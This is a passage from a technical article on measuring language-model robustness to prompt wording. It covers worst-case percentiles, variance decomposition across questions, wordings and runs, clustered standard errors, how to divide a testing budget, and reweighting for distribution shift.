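The two studies also assigned wordings differently, which may explain much of their disagreement about rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues applied each template to a whole test, so a template that suited a model poorly lowered its entire score. The Udine researchers drew a wording separately for each question, so good and bad wordings largely cancelled out. Neither study ranked models by a minimum or a low percentile, so the stable rankings in the Udine study are not evidence that worst-case rankings are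 stable.

The models can also be ranked by consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to every wording. On average, the 34 models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. But consistency is a poor basis for choosing a model. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while the opposite held for larger models (0.79). Several of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as they would if they always picked the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent.

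### Steady accuracy and changing answers

Adding irrelevant text, like changing the template, can leave accuracy almost unchanged while changing which questions a model answers correctly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random letter strings in front of benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts, and compared the success rates.

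They report three summaries of the changes. The first is the average change. The second, which they call instability, is the average size of the change regardless of direction. The third, a tail average, is the average loss over the 10% of questions with the largest losses. The table shows five of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last three columns are in percentage points.

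| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on the 500 questions didn't change, but its instability was 4.3 points, which means it lost about 11 questions' worth of correct answers on some questions and gained about 11 on others. Nearly all of the loss fell on 50 questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are about equally accurate without the added text, but GPT-5.4 loses 2.6 times as much on its worst-affected questions.

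A tail average of changes needs a correction for chance, because it selects the questions with the largest apparent losses. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of success on every question and the added text had no effect. The success rates with and without the text, each from 20 runs, would still differ by luck, and the worst tenth of questions would show an average loss of about 28 points. Zhang and colleagues estimate this false loss by repeatedly drawing both sides of the comparison from the runs without added text and averaging the results. They then subtract it, and correct instability the same way. The table gives the corrected figures. If the added text doesn't make the runs much noisier, the corrected loss is more likely to be too low than too high, because the questions with the largest real losses are not always the ones with the worst luck.

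These results come from models with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its worst-tenth loss from 19.7 points to 6.4. The affected questions also differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. A list of questions that are fragile for one model is therefore little help in testing another.

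### Matching the figure to the decision

A product team that wraps every request in the same template needs to know how well that template works, not the average over templates it will never use. But choosing the template and measuring it on the same questions is risky. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 prompts for each of three small open models, using five random samples of questions. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, the prompt rankings for Qwen2.5-7B had an average correlation of 0.86 between samples, yet four different prompts came first across the five samples. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first in each sample.

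Choosing the wrong prompt makes little difference when the best few are nearly equal. But luck inflates the chosen prompt's score, so the team should measure that prompt again on new questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues also advise. Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest mean after subtracting a penalty for variation between samples. In their GSM8K results, this did better than choosing by the mean alone in three of nine cases, equally well in four and worse in two, although they say it consistently matches or improves on the mean. Five samples are too few to show which method is better.

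Averages mislead most easily in regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a system has made anything worse, because new successes cancel new failures. Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma-4-12B with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, and the average loss from irrelevant text shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1. A team that tracked only these two averages would have missed that the loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions grew from 24.5 points to 40.7.

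The team can catch such changes by running both versions on the same questions and wordings and counting new failures separately from new successes. Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change because of random decoding alone.

The table gives a main figure for each of five common decisions, and what to check before relying on it.

| Decision | Main figure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
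| Serving one-off users, who each ask a question once | Mean over questions and wordings, weighted to match real use | Whether some questions fail under most wordings, using a low percentile or tail average over questions |
| Running a product with one fixed template | Score of that template on questions that played no part in choosing it | How often the verdict changes when users reword the question inside the template |
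| Withstanding repeated attempts by an adversary | Share of questions right under all $k$ wordings, with $k$ at least the number of attempts the system allows, or the minimum from a search of that size | That every model faced the same $k$ or the same search, and that a person has read the failing wordings |
| Selecting a model | The figure that fits the intended use, chosen before testing | The confidence interval for the difference between models, and whether the mean and a tail figure favour the same model |
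| Regression testing | Number of new failures and number of new successes, on the same questions and wordings | How many verdicts change when the old version runs twice, and the average loss on the worst-affected questions |

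## How many wordings, questions and runs are needed

The number of wordings determines how low a quantile a report can estimate. The number of questions determines how well its figures generalize to other questions, and repeated runs show how much of the variation is chance. Adding more of one doesn't make up for having too few of another. A test of 5,000 questions under ten templates measures performance on those ten precisely, but the 5th percentile across all possible templates could still be well below the worst of the ten.

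### Wordings needed for a quantile

An evaluator can put a lower limit on a quantile without knowing anything about the shape of the score distribution. Each randomly drawn wording has a chance of at least $q$ of scoring at or below the $q$-quantile. The chance that $n$ independent wordings all score above it is therefore at most $(1-q)^n$, so the lowest of the $n$ scores is at or below the quantile with a probability of at least

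$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Once this reaches 95%, the lowest score is a 95% lower confidence bound on the quantile. The table gives the smallest $n$ for three confidence levels and the confidence reached with ten wordings.

| Quantile | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | Confidence with 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 9 | 11 | 17 | 94% |
| 10th percentile | 22 | 29 | 44 | 65% |
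| 5th percentile | 45 | 59 | 90 | 40% |
| 1st percentile | 230 | 299 | 459 | 10% |

If the lowest score over 59 wordings is 62%, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the wordings in the population score 62% or more. With ten wordings, a common number in published studies, the evaluator can state this with only 40% confidence.

As the number of wordings grows, the lowest score becomes an overly cautious lower bound on the 5th percentile. With 93 wordings, the second-lowest score is also a lower bound with 95% confidence, and with 124 the third-lowest is. These bounds are usually tighter, and a single invalid wording can't determine them.

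Ranked scores also give a two-sided interval for the 5th percentile. The number of sampled wordings that score at or below it follows a binomial distribution. With 100 wordings, this number is between 2 and 10 about 95% of the time, so the interval from the 2nd-lowest to the 11th-lowest score covers the 5th percentile with about 95% confidence. With 1,000 wordings, the interval is narrower relative to the sample, running from about the 37th-lowest to the 64th-lowest score. The median needs far fewer wordings; with ten, for example, the 2nd-lowest and 9th-lowest scores enclose it with 98% confidence.

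All of this requires wordings drawn independently from the population. Ten paraphrases that a language model writes in a single reply don't qualify, because each one depends on those before it. A set of near-copies counts as fewer wordings than it contains. If the evaluator tests every template in a fixed pool and cares about no others, the choice of templates adds no sampling error. A curve that levels off as wordings are added, like BenchDrift's, can't replace the calculation.

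For right-or-wrong results, the same reasoning limits the failure rate when no failures appear. If all $n$ cases pass, the highest failure rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that answers one question correctly under 20 wordings could still fail on up to about 14% of the question's other wordings. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 wordings, all answered correctly. The usual formula for a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, gives zero when nothing fails, which wrongly implies certainty. It also works poorly when accuracy is close to 100%. For 29 correct answers out of 30, it gives an interval of 96.7% plus or minus 6.4 points, which extends past 100%. Wilson's interval, which most statistical software provides, runs from 83% to 99%.

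The $n$ in these formulas must count independent cases. Suppose a model passes 100 questions under 20 wordings each. Up to about 3% of all questions might still fail under every wording, because a sample of 100 could miss them all. The 0.15% limit from dividing 3 by 2,000 therefore doesn't apply to new questions.

### Noise that looks like fragility

Suppose 100 templates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an evaluator tests each on its own random set of 100 questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is near 70%. The 5th percentile is near 73%, and the expected maximum is about 90%. A report could therefore show a 20-point spread between templates that are equally accurate.

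Adding templates lowers the minimum but does not raise the 5th percentile. Using more questions per template reduces the noise, but slowly. It takes 1,600 questions per template to cut the standard deviation to 1 point and raise the 5th percentile to 78.4%.

A remedy that takes less computation is to test every template on the same questions. An unusually hard set then lowers all the scores together instead of making some templates look worse than others. The remaining noise comes from random decoding and from questions that suit some templates better than others. If these two sources account for half the variance of individual results, the standard deviation between templates falls from 4 points to 2.8, the expected minimum rises to 73%, and the 5th percentile rises to about 75%. But the shared questions might be easier or harder than average, so the overall level of the scores is still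 uncertain by about 2.8 points.

The evaluator can correct for much of the remaining bias, first by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. If the standard deviation is 4.5 points for the observed scores and 4 points for the noise, the variance of the true scores is about $20-16=4$, so their standard deviation is about 2 points.

The next step is shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the mean. The usual method multiplies each score's distance from the mean by the ratio of true to observed variance, here 0.2. This gives the best estimate for any single template, but it leaves the scores too close together to estimate a percentile. If the scores follow a bell curve centered on 80%, the 5th percentile would come out at 78.5% instead of the true 76.7%. Multiplying by the square root of the ratio, about 0.45, restores the true standard deviation of 2 points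 and gives 76.7%. If the noise variance is larger than the observed variance, the report should state that the test detected no difference between templates. PromptEval reduces noise in a related way, by pooling evidence from similar templates.

Question-level percentiles have the same bias. If a model succeeds on exactly 90% of the wordings of every question, and the evaluator tries ten wordings of each, the 5th percentile of the observed success rates is 70%. A reader might conclude that some questions are much more fragile than others, although the model's true success rate is the same for all of them.

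### Question, wording and run variance

To correct for noise, the evaluator has to know how large it is. Let $p_{ij}$ be the success rate of question $i$ under wording $j$ over many runs, and let $s_i$ be the average of these rates over the question's wordings. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result $Y$ is then the sum of three terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(s_i)}_{\text{question}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[\operatorname{Var}_j(p_{ij})]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{ij}[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})]}_{\text{run}}.$$

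Two disagreement rates are enough to estimate the wording and run terms. Two runs of a wording with success rate $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice the run variance, so half the average disagreement between runs of the same wording estimates the run term. Half the disagreement between different wordings of the same question estimates the wording and run terms together. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues found disagreement rates of 6.6% between runs of the same wording and 17.2% between different wordings. These rates imply a run variance of 0.033 and a combined variance of 0.086, which leaves 0.053 for wording.

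Romanou and colleagues found in Brittlebench that wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The share was lower for the two commercial models but still above 25%. Brittlebench counts any variance between runs as variance due to wording.

The wording share was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in question difficulty dominated on TruthfulQA, ARC, MathQA and LogiQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the subjects in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mostly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing is another possible explanation, especially for GPQA, whose questions are very hard. When a model is guessing, a small change in wording can easily change its answer.

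Scoring failures probably also inflate the wording term. The scoring script accepted an answer only inside a specific tag. Putting quotation marks around a prompt that included worked examples cut Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would get about 25% on four-option questions, so the model must often have left out the tag or broken the required format. The typos were also severe, because the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of being altered. "About half" is therefore best read as an upper limit for these alterations, and an evaluator using milder paraphrases should run a pilot to measure the share.

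The largest drop in a group of alterations depends on the size of the group. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst of six word-level changes lowered average accuracy by 6.49 points, and the worst of three kinds of padding lowered it by 1.87. Across all possible sets of three word-level changes, the worst drop averages 5.35 points. The unequal group sizes therefore explain about one point of the difference, and word-level changes still lower accuracy more than padding does.

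Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or new lines had the largest effect, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when prompts had no worked examples, compared with 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation. The 63% has no baseline, and a harmless change can swap two nearly tied models by turning a few right answers wrong and a few wrong answers right.

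### When repeated runs help

Repeated runs reduce only the variance that comes from differences between runs on the same question, so their benefit is limited. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half and six by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If a model answers in a single token without reasoning first, the evaluator can avoid repeated runs by using the probability the model gives to the correct answer as the score for each question.

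Miller advises against turning off random decoding to reduce run variance, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting, because this can turn run variance into variance between questions. In his example of a true-or-false test, deterministic answers remove the run variance but triple the variance between questions, because success rates above 50% become 100% and those below become 0%.

The same thing can happen between wordings. Suppose that, when sampling, a model gets one wording right 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. With deterministic decoding, it might always get the first right and the second wrong, so a 10-point difference becomes a 100-point one. That result is correct for a product that uses deterministic decoding, but it exaggerates the effect of wording for a product that samples its answers.

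Results on some tasks vary little between runs. In *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), models judged whether mathematical statements were true or false. The test used theorems from Mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics, and reworded each in up to eight ways. One experiment ran every wording eight times with random decoding. Among the theorems that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged correctly in their original wording, 35.4% had a rewording that failed in at least six of the eight runs. Including rewordings that failed less consistently raised the figure only to 37.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Chance therefore explains few of these failures, though a one-word answer leaves less room for randomness than a long solution does.

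For estimating an average, running a new wording is usually better than rerunning an old one, because it averages out both wording and run variance. Second runs are mainly useful for separating the two variances, and a sample of them is enough. If the runs disagree in 6% of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the estimated run variance is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.007.

### Clustered and paired standard errors

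A model's results on different wordings of the same question are not independent. Thomas and Thomas measured this by shuffling each model's right and wrong verdicts across all the statements, which kept its accuracy the same but broke the link between a theorem and its rewordings. The share of theorems judged correctly under every wording averaged about 9 percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, so failures were more concentrated on particular theorems than chance would produce. The difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis.

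An evaluator who treats 600 questions under ten wordings as 6,000 independent results will therefore report too small a margin of error. Miller brought a standard remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to language model evaluation. It treats related results as a cluster, here the wordings of one question. For $n$ results in all, with $s_{ic}$ the $i$th result in cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ the overall mean, it is

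$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The second grows when results in the same cluster are high or low together. If every question has the same number of wordings, you can get almost the same answer more easily by averaging each question's results and dividing the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of questions.

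DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage. In Miller's data from Anthropic models, accounting for this clustering tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The closest parallel to paraphrases is MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 results were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

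With $N$ questions and $K$ wordings of each, the number of independent results that would give the same precision is

$$\frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the question term's share of the total variance. As $K$ grows, this approaches $N/\rho$. If half the variance is between questions, 600 questions are never worth more than 1,200 independent results, however many wordings each one has. For a model that is less sensitive to wording, $\rho$ is higher and extra wordings add even less to the precision of the mean.

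When every question uses the same few templates, an unlucky choice of templates affects all the questions at once, and clustering standard errors by question doesn't account for this. If the true scores of templates have a standard deviation of 2 points, testing five templates adds a standard error of 0.9 points, which more questions can't reduce.

To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same questions and analyse the difference in their results on each one. This largely cancels out the effect of questions that are hard for both models. When the two models' results have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to their correlation. Miller says the reduction is a third in an example with a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half. If a test has many wordings, the evaluator should average each question's differences over its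 wordings before calculating the standard error. If each model's average has a standard error of 1.2 points and the correlation between their question averages is 0.6, the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 without pairing.

Most of this gain comes from testing both models on the same questions rather than the same wordings, since models often fail on different wordings. Both models should still get identical wordings, so that any invalid wordings appear in both tests.

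### Intervals for worst-case figures

Many evaluators calculate intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, recalculate the figure, and repeat this thousands of times. The method works for most averages, although Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages.

The bootstrap fails for the minimum over wordings. A resample contains only wordings already tested, so its minimum cannot be lower than the observed one. With ten wordings and no ties, 65% of resamples have exactly the observed minimum, and the rest have a higher one. The interval therefore extends upward from the observed minimum, while the population's true minimum is at or below that value. The 5th percentile of 20 or fewer wordings has the same problem, because it is the minimum. An interval from ranked scores is a better choice for a percentile. With too few wordings,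 it makes the problem visible because no sampled score is low enough to serve as the lower end.

The share of questions right under all $k$ wordings is easier to handle. It is an average over questions, so resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, works well. The subset method of Cao and colleagues also works here, and for right-or-wrong results it needs only a formula. If a question has $K$ wordings and the model gets $c$ of them right, the share of choices with no failure is

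$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}.$$

A question answered correctly in 18 of its 20 wordings scores 0.55 at $k=5$. Averaging these scores over questions gives an unbiased estimate of $W(k)$ and allows a fair comparison between questions with different numbers of wordings. It can't estimate the result for more wordings than the evaluator tested.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford 6,000 answers. A pilot suggests an accuracy of about 80%, with a variance of 0.08 between questions, 0.05 between wordings and 0.03 between runs. The last two are close to the values for Qwen-3 8B. With $N$ questions, $K$ separately written wordings of each and $R$ runs per wording, the variance of the mean is

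$$\frac{0.08}{N}+\frac{0.05}{NK}+\frac{0.03}{NKR}.$$

The table compares ways to allocate the budget. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the last column gives the typical error in a single question's success rate.

| Questions | Wordings per question | Runs per wording | Standard error of the mean | Standard error for one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 600 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
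| 300 | 20 | 1 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

To estimate only the mean, the best plan is to ask each of 6,000 questions once, in a randomly chosen wording. The sample still covers the population of wordings, because the wording varies from question to question, but it gives almost no information about which questions are fragile.

New questions may cost much more than new answers, since someone has to write each one and check its answer key. If a question costs $c$ times as much as an answer, the most precise mean for the money comes from about

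$$K=\sqrt{c\times\frac{\text{wording variance}+\text{run variance}}{\text{question variance}}}$$

wordings per question. With the variances above, that is five wordings when a question costs 25 times as much as an answer, and ten when it costs 100 times as much.

With 600 questions, the share answered correctly under all ten wordings has a 95% margin of error of at most 4 percentage points. To find the fragile questions, an evaluator can work in two stages, for example by testing 500 questions under ten wordings each and then testing the 50 lowest-scoring questions under 20 new wordings each. Some questions will score low in the first stage only by chance, so the evaluator should report success rates for those 50 from the new wordings alone.

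Estimating a template-level quantile requires a different split between templates and questions. Suppose the true template scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and every template gets the same questions. With 12 templates and 500 questions, the noise in each score is about 1.3 points, but there is a 54% chance that none of the templates is in the worst 5% of the population. With 60 templates and 100 questions, that chance falls to 5%, but the noise rises to 2.8 points. An uncorrected 5th percentile would then be about 5.7 points below the mean, when the true gap is 3.3. The second plan is better if the evaluator corrects for noise, because no correction can make up for untested templates. These sample sizes assume that the population stays the same, and inputs that change over time need larger samples.

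### Published guidance on sample sizes

Thomas and Thomas give 95% margins of error for the share of theorems judged correctly under every wording, assuming that share is about 75%. The margin is 18 percentage points with 20 theorems, 12 with 50, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200, close to what the ordinary formula for a proportion gives. Thomas and Thomas recommend 50 theorems for detecting gaps of more than 20 points between models, 100 for gaps of more than 15 and 200 for gaps of more than 10.

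These recommendations are somewhat optimistic. If two models are tested on separate questions and truly differ by 10 points, 200 questions per model give about a 64% chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance requires about 300 per model, or about 3,300 if the true difference is 3 points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces these numbers, by half if the correlation between their scores is 0.5.

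The FormInv results show that 50 theorems are too few to rank all the models. In the experiment with repeated runs, between 4.0% and 35.4% of the theorems each model knew had a rewording that it reliably got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly worse than most of the others. Its interval, 22.9% to 50.0%, overlaps with that of DeepSeek R1, which reaches 30.6%, although Thomas and Thomas describe Haiku's interval as separate from every other model's. They rightly decline to rank the models between 8% and 18%.

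They are less cautious about an existing mathematics benchmark, MathCheck. Their method flags a paraphrase as faulty when most models pass the original question but fail the paraphrase. It flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models. Judging by the percentages, each model was only one question ahead of the next before the removal, so the original order was already close to a tie. The method also favours the majority, because GPT-4o lost credit for correct answers to three of the flagged paraphrases, while the models that had failed them only had failures removed. Even if the four paraphrases are faulty, the test is too small to show that GPT-4o ranks second or fourth.

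Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) recommend a smaller number in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*. They used 16 base questions from each of six datasets and altered each question's tone, spacing, punctuation, capitalisation, length and sentence form. To choose the number, they drew random sets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 questions from TruthfulQA, 500 times for each size, and calculated how much the effect of an alteration varied between the questions in each set. For five of their six measures, this variation levelled off by 16 questions. The measures track changes in a model's internal state, text, confidence and imitation of the user's style, but not whether its answers are correct.

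A measure that has levelled off can still be imprecise. The standard deviation between questions settles near a fixed value as the sample grows, but the standard error of the average keeps shrinking, so 128 questions give an average almost three times as precise as 16 do. Omar and colleagues measured how much Gemini 2.5 Flash's text changed on six datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest average was 0.226 and the highest was 0.411, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, so even these two are not clearly different.

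Omar and colleagues warn that measuring rare or worst-case failures may need larger samples. Sixteen questions are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, because a score of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

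## Test sets for inputs that change over time

The sample sizes in the previous section are based on the assumption that users keep sending the same kinds of question in the same proportions. When the proportions change, some robustness figures fall and others stay the same.

### Known groups

Suppose a test contains two types of question. The model succeeds on 95% of the wordings of every type 1 question and 70% of the wordings of every type 2 question. Type 1 makes up 90% of the test, but in deployment users send the two types equally often.

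| Figure | Test mix (90/10) | Deployment mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| 5th percentile of per-question success | 70% | 70% |
| 25th percentile of per-question success | 95% | 70% |
| Tail average, worst 20% of questions | 82.5% | 70% |
| Right under all of 5 wordings | 71% | 47% |
| Worst group | 70% | 70% |

The 5th percentile doesn't move because type 2 already made up more than 5% of the test. If type 2 had made up 4%, the 5th percentile would have started at 95% and dropped to 70% once type 2 reached a 5% share. The worst-group score doesn't depend on the mix, and no mix of these two types can have a lower mean. That makes it a safe figure for someone who can't predict the mix, but here it is 12.5 points below what users get on average.

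An evaluator who knows the new mix can calculate the new mean from the old results. Each question gets a weight equal to its type's share in deployment divided by that type's share in the test. The weights are 0.56 for type 1 and 5 for type 2, which gives a weighted mean of 82.5%. The same weights work for percentiles and tail averages.

Reweighting costs precision, because a few questions now count for a lot. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted questions would be as informative:

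$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 questions in the 90/10 mix, the formula gives an effective sample size of 360. If type 2 had made up only 1% of the test, it would give about 40. The formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups. Type 2 results vary more, so with one answer per question the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points, the same as for 240 evenly split questions.

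A change in the mix of test inputs can also reverse a ranking of models. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, had eight open models sort film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They then replaced a growing share of the test set with reviews from the hardest class for the models. The table shows the accuracy of three models.

| Model | Original mix | 45% replaced | Hardest class only |
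|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 51.3% | 35.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 37.5% | 35.3% |

Phi-4 starts 12 points ahead of Mistral-7B but falls behind once about 39% of the reviews have been replaced. Readers can calculate this point using only the first and last columns, because accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the accuracies in those columns. If a report lists a score for each group, readers can therefore work out the mean for their own users.

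The list should cover every group, since two models may do worst on different groups. Cetinkaya and colleagues also had the models detect toxic comments, using comments labeled with the groups they concerned. Their best combination of the eight models was right 72.1% of the time overall, but only 59.7% on comments about White people, its worst group. On their own, Phi-4 did worst on comments about Muslims (57.7%) and GPT-OSS-20B did worst on comments about less common religions (37.9%).

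### A shift of limited size

Evaluators often don't know which groups will grow, but they may be willing to assume a limit on the total change. A common measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. A distance of 0.03 means that no kind of input, however defined, gains or loses more than 3 percentage points of traffic. The distance between the 90/10 and 50/50 mixes is 0.4.

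If the test and deployment distributions differ by at most $e$, the deployment quantile at level $a$ is no lower than the test quantile at level $a-e$:

$$Q_{\text{deployment}}(a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{test}}(a-e).$$

To see why, let $x$ be the deployment quantile at level $a$, so that at least a share $a$ of deployment inputs score $x$ or less. The share of test inputs scoring $x$ or less can be smaller by at most $e$, so it is at least $a-e$. The test quantile at level $a-e$ is therefore at most $x$.

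To report a 5th percentile that still holds after a shift of 0.03, the evaluator therefore has to use the test's 2nd percentile. The table shows how many random wordings are needed for the lowest score to be a lower bound on that percentile with 95% confidence.

| Allowed shift | Test percentile to report | Wordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5th | 59 |
| 0.01 | 4th | 74 |
| 0.02 | 3rd | 99 |
| 0.03 | 2nd | 149 |
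| 0.04 | 1st | 299 |
| 0.05 | True worst case | No random sample is enough |

If 5% of deployment inputs are new, they could make up the entire lowest-scoring 5%. In that case, only a worst-case figure that covers every input users might send gives any protection.

If scores range from 0% to 100%, a shift of 0.03 lowers the mean by at most 3 points, but it can replace three-fifths of the worst 5% of inputs with complete failures, which score 0%. So if the worst 2% of test inputs average 60%, the guaranteed minimum for the average over the worst 5% of deployment inputs is only 24%.

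Tail figures can depend heavily on the input distribution in practice too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, and its estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate the prompts. The prompts were token strings built by a mathematical procedure, so this doesn't show how much a change in real users' inputs would matter.

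Choosing $e$ is the hard part of using the bound. One starting point is half the sum of the absolute changes in group shares between two months of logs, but this tends to be too low because it misses changes within groups.

### Groups that nobody has named

Drift may favour a group that the evaluator never thought to label. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, calculate the worst average result over all subgroups above a minimum size. The evaluator chooses the attributes that can define a subgroup, such as topic, region or question length. A distribution $Q$ counts as a subgroup of the test distribution $P$ if

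$$P=aQ+(1-a)Q'\quad\text{for some } a\ge\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the minimum size and $Q'$ is the distribution of everyone else.

The worst subgroup of size $\alpha$ is formed by adding the attribute values with the highest expected loss until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Its average is therefore a tail average of the expected losses. In the two-type example, the worst 20% consists of all the type 2 questions and an equal number of type 1 questions, and it averages 82.5%. This equals the mean that users get in deployment, because the 50/50 mix is a subgroup of the 90/10 mix with a size of 20%. More generally, the tail average over the worst 20% bounds the mean loss for any deployment mix in which no kind of input becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test.

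Evaluators have to estimate expected losses because a test usually records only one result per question. Using the raw results would put all the failures into one subgroup, so any model with 80% accuracy would score 0% on its worst 20%. Li and colleagues instead split the data in half. They train a separate model on one half to predict the loss from the attributes, then average the highest predicted losses on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

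They suggest basing $\alpha$ on the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect. In data on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up about 5%. For every model they tested, the error in the predicted dose for the worst 5% of patients was six times the average. An evaluator can also set the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest subgroup size for which the loss stays within that limit.

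Li and colleagues also tested whether old data can be used to predict which model will hold up best later. They compared four models that recognise land use in satellite images. On images from 2002–2013, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, 2.44. CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a model trained on far more varied images, had an average loss of 2.78 but did much better on the worst subgroups. On images from 2016–2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was also more accurate overall (56% against 51%), and its loss on images from Africa was lower (3.08 against 4.46). The result is encouraging, but the test is weak because it covers one change over time and four models, and earlier work had already found that CLIP WiSE-FT held up well on this dataset.

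This method and reweighting both depend on two assumptions that can fail. The first is overlap, meaning that everything users send has some share of the test. It fails when wholly new inputs appear. If a company launches a product that no test question mentions, questions about it have a share of zero, so no weight can make up for their absence and no subgroup of the test contains them. The second is that the expected result for a given kind of input stays the same. A question about a tax allowance may keep its wording while its correct answer changes with the law. The total variation bound can still hold when new inputs appear, as long as the total shift stays within $e$, but it also requires each input's score to stay the same.

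### What reweighting misses

Reweighting by topic or length adjusts only for differences that the evaluator has measured. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study the remaining differences. Some are outside the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but are lost when software converts it into the numbers used to calculate the weights.

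They bound the resulting error in the average loss by

$$\rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The evaluator can estimate two of these quantities, $\sigma$ and $\nu^2$. $\sigma$ is the typical error in predicting a result from the measured variables. $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight when the weights average 1, which equals the number of questions divided by the effective sample size. The other three depend on the omitted variables, so the evaluator has to assume values for them. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in results that the omitted variables would explain, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase $\nu^2$, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two effects coincide.

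In the two-type example with one answer per question, $\sigma$ is about 0.25 and $\nu$ is 1.67. If omitted variables would explain 10% of the remaining variation in results and raise $\nu^2$ by 10%, and $\rho$ is 1, its highest value, then the bound is about 4.2 points. The reweighted mean is 82.5%, so the true mean could be as low as 78.3%. Collecting more questions of the same kind would not narrow this gap.

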